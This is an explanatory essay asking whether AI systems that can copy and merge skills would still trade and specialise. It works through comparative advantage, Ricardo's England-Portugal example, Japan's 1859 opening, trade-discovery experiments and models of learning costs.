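# Why agents trade and specialise: numbers, differences in skill, and the cost of passing skills on

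## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Trade is voluntary exchange between parties that own different things and each pursue their own ends. An agent (a person, a firm, a country, perhaps a machine) specialises when it spends its time on fewer tasks than it needs done. Across a whole group, specialisation is called division of labour. Economists usually discuss trade and specialisation together because most people who specialise live by trading. A welder, for example, sells welding and buys bread. The textbook writers Cowen and Tabarrok think that without trade and specialisation people would each have to grow their own food, and mass starvation would follow. Part of their explanation is that there is far more to know than one brain can hold, so people do well to divide the knowledge among many brains and then trade.

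AI systems do not have the same limits as a human brain, so some people who study AI have asked how much of this would apply to them. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), gave one answer in a short note on LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning and AI. He says that trade and specialisation seem to matter mainly in a world of many individuals who have different skills and resources and a limited ability to transfer skills. He adds that AIs can copy, share and merge the numbers that hold their abilities. If he is right, AIs might have much less use for trade and specialisation than people do.

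He was writing against people who expect humans and AIs to prosper by trading with each other. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues for something close to that, and Barnett disputed the note's account of his views in the replies.

### The terms, in one household

Suppose two people, Joan and Piet, share a flat. Each has four hours a week for housework, which consists of cooking meals and ironing shirts. In an hour, Joan can cook three meals or iron six shirts. Piet is slower at both, and can cook one meal or iron four shirts in an hour.

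A producer has an absolute advantage in a good when it can make that good with fewer resources than another producer needs. The only resource here is time, so Joan has an absolute advantage in cooking and in ironing.

Opportunity cost is the amount of one good an agent gives up to make one more unit of another. Joan takes twenty minutes to cook a meal. She could iron two shirts in that time, so her opportunity cost of a meal is two shirts. Piet takes an hour to cook a meal and could iron four shirts in that time, so his is four shirts. The opportunity cost of a shirt is the reciprocal, which is half a meal for Joan and a quarter of a meal for Piet.

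A person has a comparative advantage in a task when their opportunity cost for it is lower than the other person's. Joan has one in cooking, because she gives up two shirts to cook a meal and Piet gives up four. Piet has one in ironing, even though he irons more slowly than Joan, because he gives up a quarter of a meal to iron a shirt and she gives up half a meal. With two people and two goods, nobody can have a comparative advantage in both, because whoever gives up less for a meal must give up more for a shirt. Neither person has one if their opportunity costs are the same. For example, if Piet were exactly half as fast as Joan at both tasks, each would give up two shirts to cook a meal.

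Self-sufficiency is the case without trade, in which each agent makes all that it uses. Suppose Joan and Piet start that way and split their time evenly between the two chores:

| | Meals | Shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, two hours on each | 6 | 12 |
| Piet, two hours on each | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 20 |
| Joan, three hours cooking and one ironing | 9 | 6 |
| Piet, four hours ironing | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 9 | 22 |

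The new arrangement gives them one more meal and two more shirts from the same eight hours. Neither of them works any faster, so the whole gain comes from who does what. Piet has specialised. Joan has only partly specialised, since she still does some of both. David Ricardo made the same point about countries in 1817, with English cloth and Portuguese wine.

### Dividing work and exchanging goods

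Joan and Piet have not traded so far. The meals go on one table and nobody charges for them. Families often share kitchen work in this way, with one person chopping, another minding the stove and a third washing up before everyone eats. CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets*, a chapter in an introductory textbook, counts the way a family divides its chores as division of labour, alongside the kinds found in firms, whole economies and trade between countries.

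The chapter's worked example has no exchange in it either. Two students, Abed and Britta, prepare a joint project. In an hour, Abed can make four slides or write 300 words, while Britta can make five slides or write 600 words. If each spends half their time on slides and half on writing, together they produce 4.5 slides and 450 words an hour. If Abed only makes slides, and Britta makes one slide an hour and writes for the rest of the time, they produce five slides and 480 words. Comparative advantage explains the improvement, just as it would between two countries, but Abed sells Britta nothing. They share the benefit of the joint project.

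If Joan and Piet lived in separate flats and each owned what they made, Piet could still iron all week, but he would have to trade some of the shirts for his dinner. They would have to agree on how many shirts a meal is worth, and their interests would conflict, since Joan wants more shirts per meal and Piet wants to give fewer. CORE Econ treats this as a general feature of exchange, in which both sides gain but tend to disagree about how to split the gain. Flatmates can also quarrel about fairness, but they can eat without first agreeing on an exchange rate.

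Trade can also happen where nobody specialises. Two sisters unwrap their birthday presents, each likes the other's better, and they swap. Neither made anything, and neither will spend her time differently afterwards. They may have exactly the same skills, but both gain from the swap because they own and like different things.

The distinction between trade and specialisation matters for AI because copying could end one without ending the other. A company might run a thousand copies of one AI and give each a different job, while no copy owns or sells anything. Or two AIs with identical abilities might belong to different companies, one short of electricity and the other short of chips, and so have reason to trade. A longer essay on the same theme, *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, argues that training many specialised AIs makes little economic sense, and also asks why AIs would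 stay separate enough to need trade. Someone could accept either of these predictions and reject the other.

### Models, weights, copies and context

An AI model of the kind that answers questions or writes software is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. The program attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly towards values that would have done better. After many rounds, the weights hold whatever abilities the model has, and they are stored in a file. To use the model, a company loads the file onto its chips and starts a process called a copy, or instance. Many copies can run from the same weights at once. Each copy also has a context, which is the instructions, documents and conversation it has been given. Context has a maximum length, and reading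 something into it does not change the weights, so other copies don't have that information unless somebody passes it on.

Skill transfer means giving another agent an ability one has, whether by teaching, copying or training. Among people it is slow, and each new learner has to repeat most of it. A company can pay to train an AI once and then copy it. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI software engineers, each equal to its most celebrated human engineers, including in tacit knowledge. Because the cost of training would be spread over so many copies, the company could afford to give them far deeper expertise than it gives any employee.

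Skill transfer includes starting another copy of a model, adding one model's skill to a different model that keeps its existing abilities, and passing on what a copy has learned in its context. These need not be equally easy, and starting another copy is the simplest case because the new copy has the same weights as the original.

The word "specialised" is also ambiguous when it describes an AI. In the comments under *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, one reader objected that giving a model the background for a particular job already makes it a specialised AI. The author replied that being told which job to do, which any machine needs, is different from having the experience that makes a worker good at that job. The author expects a single system to hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them. The disagreement is partly about whether "specialised" refers to the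 work an AI does or to the abilities it has. A copy that spends its whole run on tax returns is doing specialised work, even if its weights would serve equally well for medicine. So a group of AIs could have a thorough division of labour even if all its models had the same abilities.

### Biology, the human economy and a future AI society

Gietelink Oldenziel supported his answer with a comparison of three domains. He listed what individuals in each can copy, whether they can recombine, and how much they can communicate, then described the society that goes with it. Laid out as a table, with his question marks kept, the comparison looks like this:

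| | Biology | Human economy | Future AI society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Genes, but not brains | None | Brains and machines |
| Recombination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bandwidth of communication | None or very low | Medium | Very high |
| Conflict | High | Mild | Minimal (?) |
| Cooperation | Less | Mostly | Very high (?) |
| Planning | None | Medium | Mathematical, on a cosmic scale (?) |
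| Specialisation | Much | Much | Little (?) |
| Centralisation | None | Little | High (?) |
| Sovereign individuals | Vastly many | Many, somewhat sovereign | One (?) |

Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between individuals in a given time. In biology, recombination is the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring. The note does not specify what recombines in an economy, though ideas and teams seem the most likely candidates. For AIs, recombination most obviously means merging weights. A sovereign individual is presumably one that answers to nobody above it.

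He stated the AI entries for copying, recombination and bandwidth as facts about what such systems can do, but put a question mark on every AI entry below those, including the one for specialisation. He was confident about the technical differences and was guessing at the society they would produce.

Recombination is marked "yes" in all three domains, so it cannot by itself explain a drop in specialisation among AIs. Bandwidth rises from almost nothing in biology to a medium level in the human economy, but specialisation is marked "much" in both. Either bandwidth has to become very high before it affects specialisation, or the argument depends mostly on the copying of whole minds. No row covers trade; the closest is the number of sovereign individuals, since a single sovereign would have nobody to trade with.

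### From "mainly" to "only"

The note says that trade and specialisation seem important "mainly" in a world of the kind it describes. That is weaker than "only", and a good deal harder to refute. Show its defender a group of identical agents who divide up their work, and the defender can call it an exception. "Only" gives no such room, because one clear case is enough to sink it. Gietelink Oldenziel did not assert the stronger version, so refuting it would not refute him. But it says exactly what would have to be true, and working out where it fails is a way of finding out how much "mainly" has to cover. On the stronger reading, trade and specialisation matter only where

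1. there are many individuals,
2. the individuals differ in their skills or resources, and
3. they cannot easily pass their skills to one another.

Large numbers and differences in skill are separate conditions. Ten thousand identical workers meet only the first, while Joan and Piet, two people with different skills, meet only the second. Each condition also needs to be tested separately for specialisation and for trade, since it might hold for one and not the other.

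Part of the condition on numbers is true by definition. Trade takes at least two parties, and an agent on its own has to do everything it needs done, so it cannot specialise. It is still an open question whether "many" matters, that is, whether a large group specialises or trades more than a small one, and why.

The condition on differences covers both skills and resources. Joan and Piet differ in skill. Two equally good farmers differ in resources if one has a well and the other has an orchard, and teaching each everything the other knows would not remove that difference. Not every difference in skill makes specialising worthwhile. If Piet is half as fast as Joan at everything, they gain nothing by rearranging their chores.

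Easy transfer threatens specialisation mainly by removing differences in skill. Suppose Joan could give Piet her speed at both chores at no cost. Each would then give up ironing two shirts for every meal cooked, so neither would have a comparative advantage in either chore. If they split their time evenly between the chores, they would produce twelve meals and twenty-four shirts a week. That is more than they produced by dividing the work before the transfer, and dividing it again would add nothing. This result depends on assuming that nobody gets faster with practice, switching between chores takes no time, and nobody has to buy a stove or an iron.

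*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* gives a longer list of reasons why economics applies to people. Minds cannot share their internal states, learning is slow and costly, knowledge gets lost between people, and coordination takes negotiation. Most of these fit under limited transfer of skills. The last item on the list is a separate limit, that a person whose brain is busy with law cannot use it for medicine at the same moment. Copying skills would not remove this limit, because someone who had mastered both would still have to choose between them every hour.

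## Why do two producers who differ gain from trade?

Joan and Piet gained from rearranging their chores because each gave up a different number of shirts to cook a meal. The same arithmetic works between two countries, except that each country owns what it makes and has to exchange some of it for what the other makes. Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), worked through a case in which England and Portugal can both make cloth and wine. He gave the number of workers that each country would need for a year to make a certain quantity of each:

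| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Each of these quantities counts as one unit here. Portugal needs fewer workers for both goods, so it has an absolute advantage in both. If each country makes one unit of cloth and one of wine, the two together use 390 workers. If England makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine, they use 360. England can then trade one unit of cloth for one unit of Portugal's wine, and each country has the same goods as before.

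Both countries save labour. England uses 100 workers to make the cloth it exports, and receives wine that would have taken 120 English workers, so it saves 20. Portugal uses 80 workers to make the wine it exports, and receives cloth that would have taken 90, so it saves 10. Portugal buys cloth from England even though England needs more workers to make it. Ricardo explained that Portugal gets more cloth by making wine and trading it than by moving resources from vineyards to cloth.

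The countries could also keep everyone at work and have more to consume. England's 220 workers can make 2.2 units of cloth, and Portugal's 170 can make slightly over 2.1 units of wine. That is more of both goods than the two units of each they had when self-sufficient.

### The condition for a gain

England gives up 100/120, or about 0.83, units of wine to make a unit of cloth, while Portugal gives up 90/80, or about 1.13. Suppose Portugal makes one unit less of cloth and England makes one more. The 90 workers who leave Portuguese cloth-making can produce about 1.13 units of wine, and England gives up only 0.83. The world then has the same amount of cloth and about 0.29 units more wine.

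That extra wine is the difference between the two opportunity costs. Two producers of two goods can therefore gain from specialising exactly when the ratio of one good's cost to the other's differs between them. Each should move towards the good whose relative cost is lower for it than for the other producer. If the ratios are equal, shifting work in either direction produces no extra wine.

As with Joan and Piet, the size of the absolute advantage doesn't matter. If Portugal needed only 50 workers for cloth and 60 for wine, making a unit of cloth would mean giving up 0.83 units of wine in both countries.

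Adding up workers can mislead in this case. The two countries use 330 workers if each makes one unit of each good, and 320 if England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine. The total falls by ten because England saves 20 workers while Portugal uses ten more, since it now makes a unit of wine with 60 workers to exchange for a unit of cloth that it could have made with 50. Portugal would refuse that swap. It would give at most 0.83 units of wine for the cloth, and at that rate England would save nothing. The fall in Ricardo's total from 390 to 360 is a real gain because both countries save labour.

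### The range of prices

Let the price of cloth be the amount of wine that Portugal pays for one unit. England gains if that wine would have taken it more than 100 workers to make, which means a price above 0.83. Portugal gains if the wine takes it fewer than 90 workers to make, which means a price below 1.13. Both gain at any price in between:

| Wine paid for one unit of cloth | Workers England saves | Workers Portugal saves |
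|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 32 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 44 | −6 |

Ricardo described the same limits in words. He wrote that under barter, the trade could continue only while England got more wine from a given amount of labour by making cloth than by growing vines, and Portugal got more cloth by growing vines than by making cloth. The labour each country needs to produce each good sets the limits on the price. Where the price settles between them depends on how much each country wants of each good and how well each one bargains.

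When only a narrow range of prices benefits both sides, there is little to gain from trade, and small expenses can eliminate that gain. If shipping one unit of cloth to Portugal and the wine back to England cost the equivalent of 0.3 units of wine, no price would leave both countries better off.

### Two producers are enough

Ricardo's example has only two producers, and in a footnote he reduced them to two individuals. One man is better than the other at making both hats and shoes, by a fifth for hats and a third for shoes. Ricardo thought both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other only hats.

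An invented example shows how much the two producers can gain. Suppose the weaker man can make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes in a month, and the better man 36 hats or 40 pairs. If each splits his month evenly, they make 33 hats and 35 pairs of shoes between them. If the weaker man makes only hats, and the better man makes three hats and spends the rest of the month on shoes, they still make 33 hats but now between 36 and 37 pairs of shoes. The gain in shoes is under 5%, because the better man's lead is nearly the same in both trades.

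Two individuals are enough for this kind of trade, so the first condition in the stronger version of Gietelink Oldenziel's claim is false if "many" means more than two. A bigger population might make it easier or harder for people to find a partner whose costs differ from theirs.

### What the example takes for granted

Ricardo's result depends on each side keeping what it makes and exchanging only if it wants to. These assumptions keep the price inside the range. If Portugal could seize English cloth, it would have no reason to give even 0.83 units of wine for it, and England would have little reason to specialise in cloth it was going to lose. Smith (2011), in *Exchange, Specialization, and Property as a Discovery Process*, asked how rules of property might emerge together with exchange and specialisation, which Ricardo's example does not address.

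The example also assumes that labour and capital stay in their own country. Ricardo saw that if they moved freely, both goods would be made in Portugal, which would benefit English capitalists and consumers in both countries. On his figures, two units of each good would then take 340 workers instead of 360, provided that English workers who moved became as productive as Portuguese ones. He thought labour and capital mostly stayed at home because owners feared for capital that was out of their sight, and because people disliked leaving their country to live under strange laws. Within England, he expected capital to move quickly from London to Yorkshire if profits were higher there. The examples of the hatter and the shoemaker, and of Joan and Piet, depend instead on skill not passing from one person to the other.

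The labour needed per unit is also fixed in these figures, so England's second unit of cloth needs 100 workers, just like its first. In practice, a country that expands one industry may have to use worse land or less suitable workers, which raises its opportunity cost as it specialises.

### Japan opens its ports

Economists have few chances to measure the whole gain from trade, because countries rarely go from almost no trade to nearly free trade. Japan did so after Western powers forced it to open in 1859 and accept very low tariffs. Its rulers had closed the country in 1639 and afterwards admitted only a few Dutch and Chinese ships. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used the opening to ask how much Japan's income would have had to rise in 1851–53, while it was still closed, for people to afford what they could have consumed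 with trade.

Bernhofen and Brown apply Ricardo's calculation for England to Japan. England's saving of 20 workers is the number it would need to make its imported wine minus the number it needs to make its exported cloth. For Japan, they took actual imports and exports for 1868–75, scaled them down slightly to adjust for economic growth, and valued them at Japanese prices from 1851–53, which stand in for the opportunity costs of a closed economy. If the imports are worth more than the exports at those prices, Japan was buying goods that used to be expensive at home and selling goods that used to be cheap there.

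They chose those years because Japan had not yet adopted much foreign machinery and, for example, still spun cotton by hand. The estimate is therefore meant to capture a gain from producing different things with roughly the same skills and exclude any gain from learning new methods.

The imports were worth more than the exports in all eight years, as the theory predicts, by an average of about 0.22 gold ryō per person per year. Nobody recorded Japan's national income in the early 1850s, so Bernhofen and Brown estimated it in several ways, which put the gain between 5.4% and 9.1% of GDP. They concluded that it was at most 8 or 9%. By coincidence, England's saving in Ricardo's example is also about 9%, or 20 workers out of 220.

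The figure is an upper bound because it is based on a fixed cost of making each unit of silk. If making more silk raised that cost, the true gain was smaller, though Bernhofen and Brown think not much smaller. Raw silk output more than doubled within ten years, and after an initial jump the price of silk relative to rice settled at about 50% above its old level, which suggests to them that costs did not climb steeply.

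The prices are the weakest part of the estimate. About two-thirds of the measured gain comes from woollen goods and muskets, which Japan did not produce while it was closed (it had no sheep, for instance). Bernhofen and Brown had to work out what these goods would have cost from the small quantities that the Dutch and Chinese had brought in. Goods with recorded Japanese prices account for only about a sixth of the gain. So the study is good evidence that Japan made a moderate gain, but much of that gain came from goods Japan did not make at all, and less from small cost differences like those in Ricardo's table.

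In 1971, Huber had estimated that Japanese real income rose by as much as 65%. Bernhofen and Brown object that his comparison runs into the late 1870s, when Western technology was arriving, and that he measured the wages of urban workers instead of the welfare of the whole economy. They still expect the longer-run effects of trade to be much larger than the gain they measured.

Differences between industries also seem to explain only a small part of the gains from modern trade. In a working paper using data from 1997, the economist Arnaud Costinot and his co-authors estimated that removing comparative advantage between industries would reduce countries' total gains from trade by 5.5% on average. This loss would be a far smaller share of their income, and any cost differences between products of the same industry would remain.

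### People who had to discover trade

Ricardo's arithmetic shows that a gain is available, but not that anyone will notice it. *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* (Crockett, Smith and Wilson, 2006; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2009) tested whether students at George Mason University would.

In the 2006 version, the experimenters put students at separate computers in a virtual village of two, four or eight people. Each student had a field and a house. In every period, students had ten seconds to produce red and blue items, which they divided between the two colours as they chose, and then 90 seconds to move items into houses. They earned money for what was in their own house at the end. Half of them were much better at making red items and wanted three reds for every blue. The other half were much better at making blue items and wanted two blues for every red.

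A student of the first type who did not trade could earn at most 30 cents a period, and one of the second type 26 cents. If everyone specialised and traded at the competitive price, the first type would earn 90 cents and the second 80. But a student who specialised and found nobody to trade with would earn nothing. The experimenters did not mention exchange. They told students only that they would earn cash for items "moved to your house", and let them talk in a chat room.

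Six groups of each size played for 40 periods, and 16 of the 18 groups discovered that they could give items to other people. The other two groups were both pairs. Another pair discovered it only in the 18th period, when one student typed "wonder if u can give me objects". The two students compared which colour each made faster, and by the next period both had specialised completely.

Many others never reached that point. In the table, a specialist is someone who spent at least 90% of their time on the good in which they had a comparative advantage. The last column is the share of the possible gain over self-sufficiency that the groups achieved. Both columns are averages for the final periods.

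| Group size | Specialists | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | almost 50% |
| Four | 77% | about 50% |
| Eight | 22% | just over 20% |

Three of the six pairs specialised fully and the other three stayed close to self-sufficiency, a difference that the average for pairs does not show. In the larger groups, too, most of the successful trade was between two people who had settled on each other as partners. Students in groups of eight tried exchanging with nearly everyone, but most gave up and went back to making both goods for themselves. Crockett and colleagues suggest that suitable partners were harder to find, and that having other people to turn to made it harder to build trust with any one of them.

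Merging small groups gradually into larger ones helped people specialise, but telling students in groups of four exactly what they could produce did not. In the gradual version, eight people began as four pairs, then merged into two groups of four and finally into one village. Three of the six villages moved steadily towards full specialisation, specialisation rose quickly in two others shortly after the last merger, and one stayed self-sufficient. These villages captured significantly more of the gain than those that had started with eight people, although six villages of each kind is a small sample. *Heuristic Learning and the Discovery of Specialization and Exchange* describes a computer model of the same economy in which simulated agents also did better in slowly merged groups under some settings.

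The experiment made trade unusually hard to discover. In earlier experiments, where researchers gave people a set of trading rules, markets came close to full efficiency. This experiment's results are therefore weak evidence of how well people specialise once they have shops, money and contracts. But even in a village of two, many people did not discover specialisation unaided, although it offered a threefold rise in earnings.

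The experiment also differed from Ricardo's case in two ways. Each type had a large absolute advantage in one colour, so nobody was worse at everything, and output of that colour rose faster than the time spent on it. A student who was good at red made about 23 reds by spending half the time on them and 130 by spending all of it. If output had risen in proportion to time, that student could have earned about 44 cents alone instead of 30, so specialising would have roughly doubled the earnings instead of tripling them. In several groups of four, two students who were both good at red became steady trading partners. Although their abilities were identical, each could earn a few cents more than they could alone if they specialised in opposite colours.

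## Would identical agents still specialise?

The students who were both good at making red items had identical abilities, but they still gained by concentrating on different colours and trading. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that much of the difference between working people develops after they take up different work.

In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith compares a philosopher with a street porter. For their first six or eight years, they were perhaps so alike that neither their parents nor their playmates could see any remarkable difference. They then took up different occupations, and their talents diverged until the philosopher was too vain to admit any resemblance. Smith argues that without exchange, everyone would have had to do the same work, and no such gap could have opened. The difference in talent is therefore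 often more an effect of the division of labour than a cause of it.

He also thought that natural differences are of little use without exchange. A mastiff differs from a greyhound by nature far more than a philosopher does from a porter, but because dogs don't trade, the mastiff doesn't benefit from the greyhound's speed.

Smith gave no evidence about the two children, and he probably overstated how alike they were. In a note to the edition on the online economics library Econlib, the editor points out that Smith partly ignored and partly denied that age, size or strength can suit a worker to a job. Smith's own story of how trades began also starts with a difference. Someone in a tribe of hunters is already better than the others at making bows, finds that he gets more venison by swapping bows than by hunting, and becomes a sort of armourer. Later economists asked whether specialisation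 needs a difference at the start by assuming that people begin exactly alike, so they did not have to settle how alike children are.

### The cost of learning

Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, treated skills as investments whose cost does not depend on how much they are used afterwards. A surgeon's training, for example, costs the same whether she operates every day or once a year. The return on learning a skill therefore rises with use, so people who start out alike do better if each learns something different and uses it heavily than if everyone learns everything.

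Yang and Ng (1998), in their survey *Specialization and Division of Labor*, trace the idea to Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1832 that dividing labour avoids repeated training. They also set out a small model that Houthakker published in 1956. Two identical people each have one unit of working time, and each must spend an amount *A* of it learning to make a good before producing any. After that, output equals the time spent on production. If each person makes the same two goods, each has 1 − 2*A* left for production, and together they produce 2 − 4*A*. If each makes a different good, each has 1 − *A* left, and together they produce 2 − 2*A*. If learning to make a good takes a tenth of a person's time, specialising raises their joint output from 1.6 to 1.8.

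Yang and Ng distinguish two kinds of comparative advantage. Ricardo's kind is exogenous, so it exists before anybody decides what to do, while Smith's is endogenous, created by people's own choices. In Houthakker's model nobody has a comparative advantage at the outset. An advantage appears once one person has learned to bake and the other to sew, because the baker would then have to learn a whole new trade to make a single shirt. The two have to choose different trades, because if both learn to bake, each has specialised but they have not divided the work between them.

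### What copying saves

Suppose every agent in a group wants one loaf and one shirt. Each skill takes four hours to learn, and each loaf or shirt then takes an hour to make. A self-sufficient agent spends eight hours learning and two hours working. A specialist learns one skill, makes two units, and swaps one of them for the other good, which takes six hours. The third possibility is that one agent learns baking, another learns sewing, and everyone else copies both skills for free. These are the total hours for the group:

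| | Two agents | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is self-sufficient | 20 | 1,000 |
| Everyone specialises in one good | 12 | 600 |
| Each skill is learned once and copied for free | 12 | 208 |

A hundred agents need 200 hours to make their loaves and shirts under any of these arrangements. Learning adds 800 hours if they are self-sufficient, 400 if they specialise and 8 if they copy. Specialising means that no baker has to learn to sew, but fifty bakers still learn to bake separately. Copying removes that repetition too. With only two agents, specialists already learn each skill just once, so copying saves no further time.

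Copying therefore avoids the same repeated learning that specialisation avoids, and the saving grows with the group. Once everyone can bake and sew, dividing the work makes no difference, because a loaf takes an hour whoever bakes it.

Copying saves four hours over specialisation for every agent who would otherwise learn a trade that another agent already knows. If the hundred agents wanted a hundred different goods, each could have their own trade, and specialising and copying would both take 10,400 hours, against 50,000 for self-sufficiency. Copying takes fewer hours than specialising only when there are more agents than skills, as there would be at a company running a million copies of one AI model.

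The figure of 600 hours applies only if everybody does a fair share of the work. The group could also reach 208 hours without copying if one baker made all the loaves and one tailor all the shirts. Each of them would work 104 hours while the other 98 did nothing. A generous family might accept that, but separate owners would not, because the 98 would have nothing to offer in return. With free copying, nobody works more than six hours.

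Copying also doesn't need to be instant to remove most of the reason to specialise. Suppose it takes six minutes to copy a skill. An agent who copies only one skill saves six minutes compared with an agent who copies both, whereas before it would have saved four hours. If finding a partner and agreeing on a swap takes longer than six minutes, the agents will do better by making both goods themselves.

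### Improving with practice

In the example, an agent learns a skill once and never gets better at it. Yang and Borland (1991) built a model, which *Empirical Evidence for the Endogenous Growth* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 1999) describes, in which people improve through practice. Everybody is identical at the start and wants some of every good. A person's output of a good depends on all the labour they have put into it so far, raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 2, someone with twice the accumulated labour produces four times as much. Part of every purchase is lost on the way to the buyer, and the share lost grows with the number of goods a person trades.

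At first nobody produces enough to bear that loss, so everyone is self-sufficient. After some practice, people produce enough to buy one good from a neighbour and stop making it themselves. They put the time they save into the good they sell, so they improve at it faster and soon produce enough to trade more. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four people and four goods. The people begin as separate households, form two pairs that each trade two goods, and end up in a single market where each person makes one good. Nobody can predict from the model who will make what, since anyone could have specialised in any of the goods.

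In this model, identical people still specialise unless returns to practice are weak or too much is lost in trade. If *a* is 1, twice the accumulated labour gives only twice the output, and everyone stays self-sufficient. The same happens if nearly everything people buy is lost on the way. If *a* is above 3 and little enough is lost in trade, people specialise completely from the start. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the real value of *a* is lower, because no known society began that way.

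The model also assumes that a person who stops making a good immediately forgets how to make it. Chen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but say it keeps the mathematics manageable. They also tested the model's prediction that the income gap between a country that industrialises early and one that follows later should first widen and then narrow, and found strong support for it in more than 120 years of data. This is only indirect evidence about specialisation, because the gap could also narrow if the later country copied the earlier one's technology.

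### Removing the reasons for trade

In his dialogue *The Point of Trade*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, looks for the main reason people trade. One speaker suggests possible reasons, and for each one the other describes a society where it no longer applies and asks whether people there would stop trading.

One speaker suggests that people trade because they like different things, as the two sisters did with their birthday presents. The other objects that swapping goods does not produce more of them, while people today have vastly more goods than hunter-gatherers had. He therefore assumes that everyone likes everything equally. His partner then suggests that people trade to bring together the materials for complicated goods, such as iron and copper for circuits. But an iron ingot takes the same effort whoever makes it, so this does not explain why anyone would buy iron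 instead of making it.

The second speaker next supposes that people can switch between tasks without losing any time. His partner points out that most people live far from the iron mines, so he gives everyone a teleporter. He also makes everyone genetically identical, so that nobody is born better at mining or growing fruit. He claims that even this society would have to trade a great deal to become as rich as ours. His partner eventually realises that this is because people get better at their jobs with practice.

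The last step is to let people download expertise for free, as characters do in the film *The Matrix*. The second speaker thinks this finally removes the point of trade. Yudkowsky added a note that he had later realised this was not quite right, and that a society would need two more magical powers to produce a modern quantity of goods without trade. He left readers to work out what they are.

The hundred agents who wanted loaves and shirts were already much like the society of identical people. They had the same talents and lost no time travelling or switching tasks, yet specialising still saved them 400 hours. That saving disappears if skills can be downloaded for free, as in the third row of the table.

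Free copying makes specialisation pointless only if agents can also change tasks without losing time. Suppose all hundred agents can copy both skills for free, but each needs half an hour to put away the flour and set up for sewing. If everyone makes both goods, the group needs 258 hours, including 50 for switching. If half of them only bake and the other half only sew, it needs 208. Gietelink Oldenziel's claim covers the transfer of skills but not switching between tasks.

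The dialogue also leaves out households like Joan and Piet's, where people divide the work and share the results. The second speaker asks only whether people would mine their own iron or trade for it.

### Two kinds of clone

Michael Munger, a professor at Duke University, appears to contradict Yudkowsky in his Econlib entry on the division of labour. He writes that "even a society of perfect clones would develop exchange". In his view, dividing the work creates a cost advantage where none existed before. He takes three reasons for this from Smith: workers become more dexterous with practice, they find better tools once each step is clearly defined, and they waste less time switching tasks.

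None of these reasons requires the clones to differ at the start. Munger's clones have the same talents and tastes, but they still have to learn their jobs. A clone who has baked all her life doesn't know how to sew just because her sister does. Yudkowsky also describes a society of identical people, though Munger's clones must also travel and lose time between tasks. Both men expect the people in these societies to trade. Their accounts diverge when Yudkowsky supposes that learning is free, a case Munger does not discuss.

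The word "clone" is misleading here for readers thinking of AI. A human clone starts life knowing nothing, whereas a new copy of an AI model has all the skills of the original. Munger's argument would apply to several untrained models with the same design if each still had to learn a trade at its owner's expense. It applies much less well to copies of a trained model, though these might still lose time switching between tasks, or learn things in their separate contexts.

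Munger also says that specialisation alone is enough to make advances such as currency and accounting worthwhile. That is plausible if each clone owns what she makes and looks after her own interests, as human twins generally do. Clones who shared all their property, however, would not need money among themselves.

### Differences that last because people trade

The philosopher and the porter acquired their differences by working. Trade may also preserve differences that people are born with, according to a model in Saint-Paul's *On market forces and human evolution* (2006). People in the model need both fighting and defence to survive, and a different gene governs ability at each. Each gene has a strong and a weak variant.

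Suppose a person who spends all their time on an activity can produce two units of it with the strong variant, or one with the weak variant. In the simplest version of the model, a person's fitness equals the amount of fighting or defence they have, whichever is smaller. In the long run, one unit of fighting trades for one unit of defence.

| Inherited ability | Fitness without trade | Fitness with trade |
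|---|---|---|
| Strong at both | 1 | 1 |
| Strong at one, weak at the other | 0.67 | 1 |
| Weak at both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without trade, someone who is strong only at fighting has to spend two-thirds of their time on defence, and gets two-thirds of a unit each of fighting and defence. With trade, they can produce two units of fighting and exchange one for a unit of defence, which makes them as likely to survive as someone who is strong at both.

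Without trade, natural selection eventually leaves only people who are strong at both. With trade, one weak variant can persist indefinitely, but two can't, because their carriers would sometimes have children who were weak at everything and less likely to survive. Saint-Paul also finds that small groups of hunter-gatherers, which fall between self-sufficiency and a market, lose the weak variants more slowly but still lose them eventually.

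Saint-Paul does not test this theory on human genes. The theory takes the market as given, so it cannot explain why people began to trade, but it shows a second way trade could produce the variety we see among people who trade. The presence of different talents in every trading society therefore doesn't show that trade needs them, because trade could have created or preserved many of the differences.

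### Groups that become more varied

Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) argue in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* that any group of interacting agents that optimises its performance will become more varied, up to a limit set by the variety of the work. They mean this to hold for species in an ecosystem, cells in a brain, workers in an economy and machines in a computer system. If they are right, identical agents would tend to become different wherever the work was varied enough.

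The model arranges all possible skills around a circle. Each agent has a core talent at one point, and its ability falls off on either side in a bell-shaped curve. The model also specifies which agents work together and how much of each kind of work the group needs. An automatic procedure then adjusts the agents' skills and connections until the group meets the demand as well as it can.

Suppose the demand is for two kinds of work on opposite sides of the circle. Two agents with the same core talent have to spread their skills widely to reach both, and they waste some ability on work in between that nobody wants. The group does better if each agent centres its skills on a different one of the two, because each can then stay narrow and do its work well.

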